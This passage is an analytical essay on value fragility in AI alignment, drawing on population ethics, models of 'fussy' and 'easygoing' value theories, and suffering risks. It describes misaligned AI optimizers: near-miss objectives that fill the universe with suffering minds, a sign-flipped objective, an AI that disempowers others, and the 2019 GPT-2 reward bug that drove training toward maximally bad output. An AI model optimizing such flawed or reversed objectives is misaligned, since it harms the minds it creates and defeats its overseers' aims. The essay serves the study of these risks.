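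Simon Knutsson, who argues from a suffering-focused point of view, denies that population ethics is in such trouble. He thinks people disagree about whether satisfactory theories exist because they start from different intuitions and background ideas, such as whether one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Someone who thinks it can't may find some of Arrhenius's conditions unappealing. This avoids the problem for people who share Knutsson's starting point, but everyone else would have to give up a strong intuition.

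### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI, takes the theorems as a reason not to give high-stakes AI systems an objective that ranks every outcome. He argues that learning the objective from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisors' choices between pairs of options will contain the same conflicts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related criticism of the data that developers use to align AI. People who compare two answers usually have to choose one, even if they find the two incomparable, and this can make a fully rational person look inconsistent.

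One of Eckersley's two suggested alternatives is for a system to treat some outcomes as incomparable. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the chain undecided, because if it left only one, the others would settle it by transitivity, in the wrong direction. This softens the conflict but doesn't remove it, since Arrhenius's theorem already allows incomparable populations. The theorem's conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, and a system that calls the two incomparable doesn't meet that requirement.

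The other option is to assign probabilities to the comparisons. Any complete ranking breaks at least one link in a chain of n, so the links' probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/n or more. With the four conditions above, the system must give at least one a 25% or greater chance of failing. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others.

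The theorems don't determine what an uncertain system should do. Eckersley's suggestions include asking for human supervision, searching for a clearly better action and choosing at random, and he concedes that none is ideal. If the system averages the theories it considers plausible, it has a complete ranking again and must violate one of the conditions.

### From disagreement to loss

Suppose ten theories agree in ordinary life, but the best future according to each is almost worthless by the standards of the other nine. If one of the ten is true, a civilization that picked one at random would have a 90% chance of losing almost everything of value. This is the strongest argument from moral disagreement for value fragility. However, it doesn't show which theory is wrong, and it doesn't apply to pairs like the total and critical-level views, where one theory's best future is fairly good by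 the other's standards.

If people learned their moral concepts from everyday cases, their horror at a theory's best future is an extrapolation, just as the theory's score for that future is. The horror may be no more reliable than the score, so it may not show which theory is mistaken. People can check some of these intuitions at a familiar scale, for example by asking whether a single looping experience would be a good life for one person. If it would not, a billion galaxies of copies give no reason to change that judgment. The Repugnant Conclusion can't be checked this way because it depends on numbers nobody can picture, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that people are often insensitive to scale when they judge how much charitable projects are worth. So the revulsion against hedonium is probably better evidence than the revulsion against vast numbers of mediocre lives.

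Alexander says that this is a problem only for subjectivists like himself, who think morality has to fit our conception of it, and that anyone who believes in moral facts can simply do what is actually ethical. But believers in moral facts seem to face the problem too. They still have to find out what the facts are, largely from the same everyday judgments, and could follow the wrong line without knowing it. Subjectivists have the further problem that there may be no fact about which line was right. Alexander describes his own morality as a wish to follow the red and green lines together, which leaves him unhappy with either destination.

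But even when two theories have incompatible best futures, a third future can be good according to both. In the million-year example, each theory's best plan was worth 1% of the best possible according to the other. If the civilization divides its stock in half and follows one plan with each half, the result is worth at least 71% of the best possible according to both theories.

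## How narrow the target is on different theories of value

That compromise works because both theories in the example have diminishing returns, so half the stock yields 71% of the value. On a theory that is linear in resources, half the stock yields only half the value. How easily a civilization can reach a good future therefore depends on the form of the true theory. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse work through the possible forms and conclude that most plausible theories are fussy, meaning that very few of the futures people might drift into are mostly great (worth more than 0.5).

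### A future with no obvious flaw

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future they call common-sense utopia, which most people would be delighted to get. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. On the view they call easygoing liberalism, this future is at least mostly great, because abundance and freedom are basically all that a good future needs.

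*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. The writers' own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they argue that these intuitions are mistaken.

Part of the argument is historical. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrongs. On many moral views, something as bad is happening today. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the misery of tens of billions of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.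 They attribute the historical wrongs to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, so greater wealth might not prevent similar wrongs in future.

Common-sense utopia could have flaws of this kind without its inhabitants noticing. It might be far too small, which people living in one solar system could miss because empty galaxies elsewhere don't make them worse off. It might treat digital minds as property and leave them much less happy than they could have been. If it gave them votes instead, they might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a near-total loss on the view that human values have special importance. It might divide up the galaxies badly, for example by giving them to whoever arrives first. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the collected edition of the series that includes the essay, adds that a liberal society might ban the most valuable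 goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

A future of happy, free clones might also be worth little if the diversity of lives matters. Forethought's *The Saturation View* points out that standard theories of population ethics favour uniformity. If one way of living is the best, a world where everyone lives that way has higher total and average wellbeing than a varied world of the same size, and is more equal too. A civilization that strictly followed any of these theories would therefore have no reason to keep people different, except as a means to something else.

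MacAskill and Moorhouse say that on most of these issues there is often no safe option that is acceptable on every reasonable view. That seems right, but it makes the target look narrower than it is on any single view. If hedonism is true, equality and the ownership of digital minds matter only through their effects on pleasure and pain. A civilization has to get right only the issues that matter on the true theory, which may be a small part of a list that draws on all the theories.

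They also offer a psychological explanation for why great futures seem easier to reach than they are. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, and then want something else once they have it. Visions of utopia may work the same way, since whatever lies just beyond the present seems perfect. But dissatisfaction isn't a reliable guide to what is missing, because people in a mediocre future could have engineered themselves and their descendants to be content with it.

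### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future because value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. One version of the earlier example multiplied pleasure, knowledge and friendship in the same way. If six factors have the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.021.

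Their toy model scores a future by multiplying N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average score is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the average is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

They call the 99.9th percentile the best feasible future here, but their official definition uses the 99.99th. In the five-factor model, the 99.99th percentile is a product of 0.64, so a mostly great future needs a product above 0.32. The table applies the official definition to different numbers of factors.

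| Number of factors | Average product | Best feasible product | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Futures that are mostly great |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 0.08% |

They suggest calling a theory fussy if it counts fewer than about 1% of futures as mostly great. Five factors meet that standard only just, and three don't meet it. (With the 99.9th percentile as the reference point, about 1.6% of five-factor futures are mostly great, so even five factors fall short of it.)

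The assumption that the factors are independent matters about as much. Suppose instead that whatever makes a civilization get one factor right, such as wisdom or good institutions, makes it get all of them right to the same degree. With five factors, the average product then rises from 1/32 to 1/6, and 13% of futures are mostly great. With ten, the average rises from 1/1,024 to 1/11. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse also pointed out that correlating the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. Real factors are probably correlated to some extent, since societies that protect freedom also tend to be richer and happier, but the correlation may not last once technology lets people change each feature separately.

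The uniform distribution is a further assumption, and it implies a 41% chance that at least one of five factors is below 0.1. If each factor instead falls between 0.8 and 1, the average product is 0.59 and the great majority of futures are mostly great. So multiplication isn't enough to make a theory fussy. Civilizations must also be prone to getting some factors badly wrong, and the argument for this rests on the historical examples.

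MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the model to wellbeing and to individual wealth, which is distributed roughly as a product of many factors would be. A person who has everything except relief from chronic pain may have a life much closer to the median than to the best. That is plausible for severe pain, but some factors only add to a life's value instead of multiplying it, so a person with no interest in music can still have one of the best lives.

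### Theories that are linear in resources

MacAskill and Moorhouse then classify theories by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. On a linear theory, each large region of space adds to the total independently of the others. A civilization that filled only the Milky Way with ideal lives would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to good use.

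A future that reaches every galaxy can still fall far short of the best one. Because each region adds value independently, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. It could be a planet whose civilization lasts for an epoch, or a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. If few other arrangements are even half as efficient, a near-best future must devote almost all of its resources to that one or something very close to it.

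The share of uses of resources that are at least half as efficient as the best depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose each future puts all its resources into one use, and the chance that a use is more than x times as efficient as the least efficient one is x⁻ᵃ, a power law. The proportion of futures worth at least half as much as one at the 99.99th percentile is then 2ᵃ in 10,000, which is 2 in 10,000 at a = 1 and 8 in 10,000 at a = 3. This proportion is below 1% for any a below about 6.6, so the theory is fussy by the 1% standard. If efficiency varied only as much as adult height does, nearly every future would be mostly great, because nearly everyone is more than half as tall as the tallest person in 10,000.

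MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a heavy tail by analogy with wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. These examples show that heavy tails are common, but none is a measure of intrinsic value. Reports of intense experiences are more relevant. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that both men were exaggerating, but add that minds very unlike human ones might be capable of far more extreme experiences.

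They also cite a survey that asked people to compare the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense. If intensity follows a power law with tail exponent a, the most intense experience is at least twice as intense as the second with probability 2⁻ᵃ, so the answers suggest that a is 1 or less, which is an extremely heavy tail. But people may not be able to judge such ratios, and an experience of twice the intensity may not have twice the value.

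They also argue that anyone who is merely unsure whether the tail is heavy should have a heavy-tailed expected distribution. This is mathematically true, because when a heavy tail and a thin one are averaged, nearly all of the most extreme values come from the heavy one. But the width of the target depends on how efficiency is actually distributed. Someone who is 80% confident that the tail is thin should be 80% confident that this part of the argument fails, even though the 20% chance of a heavy tail may dominate their expected values.

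The essay's conclusion rests mainly on linear theories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give little space to other theories without an upper limit. They consider superlinear theories, on which doubling the resources more than doubles the value, both less plausible and fussier than linear ones. They reject unbounded theories with diminishing returns as less plausible and fussier than theories with an upper limit. If value is the square root of well-used resources, a quarter of the resources yields half the value, but a mostly great future still requires 5 billion galaxies.

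### Theories with an upper limit on value

Common-sense utopia fills only one of about 10²² star systems, so on a linear theory it has at most about 10⁻²² of the best feasible value. A 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would then be at least 10¹⁷ times better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people consider this ranking fanatical, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an upper limit makes a theory easygoing only if the theory also has several other features.

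A limit on the value of the whole universe makes almost no difference to how narrow the target is. The universe is probably so large that it contains vast numbers of other civilizations, in which case humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over a small enough range, any smooth curve is almost a straight line. For example, suppose that a universe with x units of good is worth x/(x + 1,000,000), that other civilizations provide a million units, and that humanity can add at most one. If humanity adds half a unit, it adds 50.00001% of the value it could have added. In practice, the theory is therefore as fussy as a linear one.

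An easygoing theory has to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere, and the limit must be low enough for a small civilization to get near it. Suppose the difference is worth v(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of good measured in common-sense utopias. One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and a good civilization around every star is worth almost exactly 1.

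The theory looks very easygoing so far, but it also has to deal with suffering and other bad things. MacAskill sets out two methods. The first transforms the total good (g) and the total bad (b) separately and then subtracts, giving v(g) − v(b). The second subtracts first and then transforms the result, giving v(g − b). Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good with 1 unit of bad, or 5 units of good with no bad.

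| Outcome | Goods and bads separately | Goods and bads jointly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two methods rank the options in opposite orders, and the difference becomes extreme on the largest scale. Suppose a civilization spreads to all 10²² star systems, and the bad things in it add up to a single system's worth. The same fraction of today's global wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. The goods are worth almost 1, but the separate method subtracts 0.5 for the bads, so half the value is lost. With nine systems' worth of bads, 90% is lost. This theory is fussy in a different way from linear ones because it requires a civilization to eliminate almost everything bad. The requirement is stricter still if the harm that bad things can do has no limit, or a much higher limit than the benefit of good things.

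The joint method gives the opposite result. A civilization with misery in 49% of its star systems and good lives in the other 51% has 2 × 10²⁰ more good systems than bad ones, so v(g − b) is still almost 1. Theories of this form are the only easygoing ones in the classification.

| Form of the theory | Fussy or easygoing | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear in resources | Fussy | Most resources must go to nearly the best use |
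| Upper limit on the universe's value | Fussy | Linear in practice |
| Upper limit on humanity's difference, goods and bads separate | Fussy | Tiny amounts of bad lose most of the value |
| Upper limit on humanity's difference, goods and bads joint | Easygoing | Any large surplus of good is enough |

### Whether the easygoing theories are plausible

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise several objections to the joint theories, the first of which they call scale-tipping. If good and bad galaxies balance exactly, the future has the same value as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star then raises that value from 0 to 0.5, though nothing changes in the millions of other galaxies. Intuitively, such a small change in the balance shouldn't matter so much.

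They also object to measuring the difference that humanity makes. Suppose a distant alien civilization will produce either 0 or 1 unit of value, with equal probability. Humanity can add 1 unit in either case, or it can take an option that adds 2.1 units if the aliens produce nothing and 0.1 if they produce 1. The universe's total is equally likely to be 1 or 2 units under the first option, and 1.1 or 2.1 under the second, so the second seems plainly better. But a theory that applies v to humanity's difference scores the first at 0.50 and the second at about 0.38. Ranking the first higher violates stochastic dominance.

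Very bad futures cause further trouble. If there is a limit to how bad a future can be, then in a world already near that limit the theory may recommend an even gamble between vastly more misery and enough happiness to cancel the misery that already exists. If there is no such limit, the theory may favour human extinction. In one illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse set the worst feasible future at −10,000. Extinction is then better than survival if the chance of that future exceeds about 1 in 10,000, even if survival would otherwise guarantee the best future. (This may not follow if aliens would settle the same galaxies and do worse.)

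These are serious problems, but linear theories have their own. Scale-tipping is strange, and so is preferring a 0.001% chance of an ideal universe to a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. The theorems about population ethics showed that any complete theory must give up some strong intuition, so the fact that the joint theories violate one doesn't rule them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the joint theories as a narrow slice of the possible views, but the number of forms a theory can take doesn't determine how probable each form is. Someone who is very confident that common-sense utopia is mostly great has a reason to accept the one form that fits that judgment. The essay gives no firm answer to the separate question of how to act when unsure which form is right.

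In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the forum user OscarD proposed a theory that avoids scale-tipping. On this theory, the value of a future is the average welfare of its inhabitants multiplied by a function of their number that levels off as the number grows. If the average is negative, the function is linear instead, so that more misery is always worse. When good and bad galaxies balance, the average is zero. One more happy star system hardly changes the average or the population, so the value stays close to zero.

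MacAskill replied that this is the simplest kind of variable-value view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But he said it shares other problems with the joint theories. It has to apply to the difference humanity makes, or else it becomes linear in practice. It makes the value of one region depend on what happens in the others. It also probably makes near-term extinction look very good. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of the reason for favouring the total view.

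The proposal may also be less easygoing than it looks, because the function limits the benefit of adding people but not the benefit of making them happier. If the best feasible future has lives ten times as good as those in common-sense utopia, then common-sense utopia is worth at most 0.1, however quickly the function levels off.

### Whether fragility makes improvement worthwhile

MacAskill uses the narrowness of the target to argue for improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival this century is 80%, and a surviving civilization achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of that value (20% × 10%), while guaranteeing that a surviving civilization achieves the best feasible value would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

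Carl Shulman objected to this comparison in the discussion of the essay's summary. He argued that if value is the product of many factors, then after any realistic improvement the civilization will still get many of the other factors wrong. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold improvement but almost worthless in absolute terms. Preventing a disaster, such as a permanent and erratic dictatorship, gains far more in a world where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would otherwise lead people to a great future.

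In the ten-factor model, for example, fixing one factor completely doubles the average product, raising it by about 0.9% of the best feasible value. In a world that would reach the best feasible future if it avoided disaster, reducing the chance of disaster by one percentage point gains slightly more and is probably much easier.

MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are 100 factors but maybe not if there are five, so efforts to improve the future might achieve most when value has few factors. People could also concentrate on cases where a civilization has got all but one of the factors right, or improve all of them together. In the five-factor model, fixing one factor raises the average product from 0.03 to 0.06, whereas fixing the last factor when the others are perfect raises it from 0.5 to 1.

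He accepted Shulman's reasoning for worlds where people converge on the right values, but not for theories that are easygoing by nature. A future worth 0.9 on an easygoing theory isn't necessarily better than one worth 0.01 on a fussy theory, because each theory defines its own best feasible future as 1. He thought treating the two 1s as equal would be "a big mistake" caused by the notation.

Shulman's objection does not affect the claim that the target is narrow. It also implies that if value is several factors multiplied together and a civilization's theory has several errors, correcting one error may achieve very little until the others are corrected too.

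In a later exchange, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a reader accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether to aim at it. The reader argued that, on the series' own account, people who aim at the best future will probably miss, so they might do better to look for robust improvements on the present. Moorhouse answered that people don't have to take whatever action makes a great future most likely. For example, giving a few people all the power and hoping they choose well might make a great future more likely but have a lower expected value. He hoped that both aims would lead to similar actions in practice, though the reader pointed out that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome.

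### A narrow target and a deliberate optimizer

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how many futures are mostly great, assuming that humanity survives and that people trying to bring about whatever is best exert no more pressure on the outcome than they do today. In the discussion of the summary, MacAskill repeated that the probabilities are conditional on people not trying to optimize, and said that someone could accept that the target is narrow and still expect people to hit it.

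The series' next essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, calls it a mistake to infer from the narrowness of the target that great futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for those shapes. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, likewise accepts that a civilization must answer every important moral question correctly to reach a near-best future, but puts the odds of reaching one at about one in ten, because people might defer to superintelligent AIs on those questions.

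So the essay doesn't show that a civilization with a nearly right theory would miss the target. Its estimate deliberately leaves out extreme optimization, whereas the civilization in the argument about mistaken theories is optimizing as hard as it can. The product model shows how much difference such optimization makes. Suppose true value is the product of five factors, and a civilization can set each one independently to anything between 0 and 1.

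| What the civilization does | True value |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves all five factors to chance | 0.03 on average |
| Optimizes a product with the wrong weights (exponents) on the factors | 1 |
| Optimizes a product of four factors and leaves the fifth to chance | 0.5 on average |
| Optimizes a product of four factors, and lowering the fifth saves resources it can use | 0 |
| Optimizes a theory that counts one of the factors as bad | 0 |

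The target is equally narrow in all five cases. If the theory has the wrong weights, every factor still counts in favour of a future, so the optimizer raises each one to 1 and the mistake loses no value. If the theory omits a factor that competes for resources, or has the sign of one factor wrong, optimization does worse than chance. We can use the share of futures that are mostly great to estimate how much value an undirected civilization would probably lose, but not to predict which of these mistakes an optimizing civilization would make.

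The comparison with aircraft also omits feedback. Engineers build prototypes and can see when a bad design fails to fly, but a civilization that judges its results by its own mistaken theory gets no such signal. Optimization reliably hits narrow targets when something corrects errors along the way, and an ethical theory may have nothing to correct its errors.

The narrow target supports the fourth premise of the argument for value fragility, that outcomes selected by a theory's errors hold little true value. If those errors make the choice effectively random with respect to true value, the result will almost certainly be poor on a fussy theory. The narrow target does not support the third premise, that errors will determine the choice.

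A heavy-tailed linear theory does increase the loss from an error. Suppose an optimizer slightly misjudges which use of matter is best and picks the second most valuable. With a thin tail, the two uses are nearly equal in value, as scholarship and music were in the earlier example, so the loss is small. With a power law at a = 1, there is a 50% chance that the best use is at least twice as valuable as the second, in which case the mistake loses at least half of the achievable value.

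A civilization that optimizes hard for a mistaken theory can produce a worthless future even if the true theory is an easygoing one. Suppose the true theory is the joint one, with a low upper limit, so most undirected futures are mostly great. A civilization of hedonists could still convert every star system into copies of an experience that is worth nothing. Leaving one system for common-sense utopia would have been enough to secure half of all achievable value, but their hedonism is linear in resources, so they have a reason to convert that system too.

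## Whether a near miss can be worse than a wide miss

The hedonists in that example lose everything they could have had, but nobody in their universe suffers, so their future is worth about 0, the same as extinction. A future can also be worth far less than 0. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and distinguishes them from extinction. Different mistakes lead to the two kinds of outcome, though discussions of value fragility often call both "catastrophe".

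A theory that has nothing to do with minds usually leads to a future worth about 0. If an AI turns the universe into paperclips, everything good is gone, but nobody is left to suffer. A future worth far less than 0 must contain a vast number of minds in a bad state, and hardly any arrangements of matter contain a mind. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in a way that kills everyone, and that outcomes worse than death are much rarer. A theory that is nearly right about minds comes much closer to producing one of those outcomes, because the future it ranks highest is full of minds.

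### Why caring about minds multiplies the error

Suppose true value is N × w, where N is the number of minds in a future and w is their average welfare. If the adopted theory values paperclips, N is close to zero and w hardly matters. If the theory values happy minds, the optimizer makes N as large as it can, perhaps 10³⁰. An error that lowers w from 1 to −0.01 then changes true value from 10³⁰ to −10²⁸.

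Brian Tomasik argues that a near miss can be worse than a wide miss when aligning AI in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In one case, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds are a bit abnormal and suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have had no reason to build these brains.

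Tomasik also gives a present-day example. Some Buddhists release captive animals out of compassion, and the practice has become a business. Buddhist organizations have ordered birds in bulk, and hunters have waited nearby to catch them again after the release. Hunters would not trap birds for this purpose if nobody cared about them. Tomasik thinks human concern for animals presumably still prevents more suffering than it causes, but doubts that this will necessarily hold in a future where far more harm is possible.

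If more kinds of mind have value under a theory, the error may multiply further. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by Tomasik's crude estimate, simulating 28 cows might take as much computation as simulating one human. If a cow counts for more than a twenty-eighth of a human under the theory, the optimizer gets more value from simulating cows. If it then builds their minds slightly wrong, the result is also worse than it would be with human minds.

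### A theory that counts preferences and misses suffering

A moral theory might count only satisfied preferences, weighted by their strength, and leave out suffering. In ordinary life its recommendations are sensible, because people strongly want to avoid pain and a society that gives them what they want will relieve much of it.

Now suppose engineers know how to build two kinds of mind. One kind lives a rich life and produces 10 units of satisfied preference and 1 unit of suffering per unit of resources. The other is a small mind with a single craving, which hurts until it is satisfied and then starts again. The craving is so strong that this mind produces 12 units of satisfied preference, along with 30 units of suffering. The optimizer counts only satisfied preference, so it builds only craving minds. If true value is satisfied preference minus suffering, rich lives are worth 9 per unit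 of resources and craving minds −18. On a scale where the best feasible future, a universe of rich lives, is worth 1, a universe of craving minds is worth −2, which is worse than a universe of paperclips, worth 0.

The optimizer in this example allows suffering only because pain strengthens the cravings, which raises the score. If the pain used up resources without raising the score, the optimizer would eliminate it, and leaving suffering out of the theory would do no harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the loss from omitting something depends on how low the omitted thing can fall, and welfare can fall very far.

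Other near misses would allow suffering for different reasons. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) describes an AI that ignores the suffering of strange or voiceless minds, such as animals in simulations of the past, and an AI whose builders want to punish people they consider sinners. A third example is a classical utilitarian AI that regards suffering as bad but accepts what its construction work causes, because preventing it would delay a much larger amount of happiness. A classical utilitarian might see no mistake in this last case. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (2026) treats AI that follows flawed human values as a separate category of risk, and argues that even successful alignment with society's present values and practices could lock in a failure to prioritize preventing suffering.

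### Reversing the sign

In Tomasik's most extreme case, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, V, until a cosmic ray flips a sign and it maximizes −V. The future it scores highest is then the one with the lowest true value. This small change does so much harm because the reversed theory still contains all the information needed to identify that future. An AI maximizing a theory chosen at random would be very unlikely to find it.

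A reversed sign does more harm when the rest of the AI's theory is more accurate. If people persuade everyone that insects matter, and the AI's theory therefore includes them, a reversed sign produces torment for ants and cockroaches as well. Tomasik compares this to a human error during the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the IT staff about a suspicious email, and a staff member called it "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". Because the reply otherwise made sense, it helped hackers get into the chairman's account, whereas pure gibberish would have done no harm.

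A completely reversed theory does not count as slightly mistaken under the argument's first premise, which requires the theory to match true value in familiar cases. Its discrepancy is −2T, so it is wrong about every outcome whose value isn't zero. People who tried to live by it would notice the error within a day, so it is dangerous only if a machine acts on it before anyone checks.

Reversing one part of a theory is harder to notice than reversing all of it. A retributive theory might count suffering as bad in general but good when wrongdoers suffer, and still match other theories on hospitals and schools. Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have regarded the eternal torture of most of humanity as perfect justice. An optimizer with a retributive theory might create wrongdoers to punish them, if their punishment scored high enough.

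### The reversed reward of 2019

A reversed sign has occurred in a real AI system. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe work at OpenAI with GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human raters chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from these choices to give any continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). Training then maximized

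R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a positive number. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from natural language. In a related test with the correct sign but no penalty, the model produced strings of words like "easily easily easily!"

A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while keeping its language natural. The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the passage it started from. The researchers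 slept through the training and noticed the problem only afterward. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater stop the training, could have prevented this.

Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It was maximally bad only by the standard in the instructions, and a model could write far worse text. But the incident fits Tomasik's argument, since the output was offensive only because the rest of the system still worked.

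Yudkowsky, writing two years before the incident, considered ways to make a reversed sign less harmful. One is to add a decoy to the AI's values, so that it regards a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it as the worst possible thing. A reversed AI would then fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the AI would see that the decoy creates the danger and would leave it out of its successors. He prefers an early AI without a full description of human values. People would train it to avoid death and fates worse than death under the same label, "bad", so reversing its goal wouldn't single out the worse fates.

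The drawback is that an AI that puts death and torment under one label has no reason to prefer death. More generally, protection against a reversed sign can make other near misses worse. Tomasik notes that "positive utilitarianism", which counts happiness and ignores suffering, would be the safest form of utilitarianism if the sign might flip, because the worst future by its standard is an empty one. But a positive utilitarian AI would fill the universe with minds, and if it built them slightly wrong, it would ignore their suffering. Negative utilitarianism is safest against that error because it gives an AI no reason to create happy minds, but an AI with the sign reversed would create as much suffering as possible.

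### How likely the harmful near misses are

The 2019 incident prompted an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One commenter argued that a reversed sign would be that bad only if everything else about the AI were nearly perfect, including its description of human values. Another thought that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would most likely fail to learn anything, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before people noticed at under one in a million. This commenter found the bug more plausible in an AI that first became very capable and then received a goal, which it took literally. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* reports a higher estimate from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who informally put the chance of a near-miss catastrophe at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. These are guesses, but even people who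 take a total reversal seriously seem to think it unlikely.

Less extreme errors are more likely, and many of them are harmless or merely wasteful. Cross and colleagues proved that an almost perfect theory can have a spike at the worst possible state, but someone would have to know where that state is to put the spike there. A spike in a random place would probably land on a state with no minds in it. For the same reason, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to assume errors with heavier tails for worse outcomes to get their "infinite" case, in which harder selection makes the result worse without limit. Cross and colleagues expect most natural theories that pass a strict test of accuracy to do well. *Formalizing the fragility of values* is less optimistic. It expects a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximate theories that might end up in an AI to be catastrophic and another non-trivial fraction to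 lead to a good outcome. Neither paper estimates how many theories would lead to something worse than extinction.

Errors about minds don't all lead to suffering either. The optimizer may build things that aren't conscious, which are worth 0, or minds that are happy but less happy than they could have been. Tomasik points out that many AIs with a distorted idea of sentience might create much less of it, and so perhaps less suffering, than an AI with fully human values. An optimizer would fill the universe with misery by accident only if its theory counted misery as something good. That error seems less likely than missing the best kind of happiness, because humans and animals in agony usually try to escape it. Mistaking craving for enjoyment is more likely, because wanting something and enjoying it usually go together. Behaviour would also be a poor guide to whether a simulated mind was suffering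 if it had no means of escape.

A partly correct theory may also contain a safeguard. In the example of the two minds, the optimizer chose craving minds because its theory gave suffering no weight. If the theory gave suffering a tenth of its proper weight, rich lives would score 9.9 and craving minds 9, so the optimizer would build rich lives. Anything above about 7% of the proper weight would be enough. That threshold depends on the numbers, though. If craving minds produced 40 units of satisfied preference and 60 of suffering, they would be about as bad as before, at −20, but the optimizer would reject them only if its theory gave suffering more than half its proper weight.

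*P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* considers the hope that any AI with even a rough picture of human values would avoid suffering, since avoiding it is such a basic value. It replies that an AI may find it hard to learn which experiences count as suffering, and that some human value systems don't treat all suffering as bad. Tomasik takes the hope more seriously, because an AI that builds minds slightly wrong might still know to prevent the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer would have no objection to simulating people in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful.

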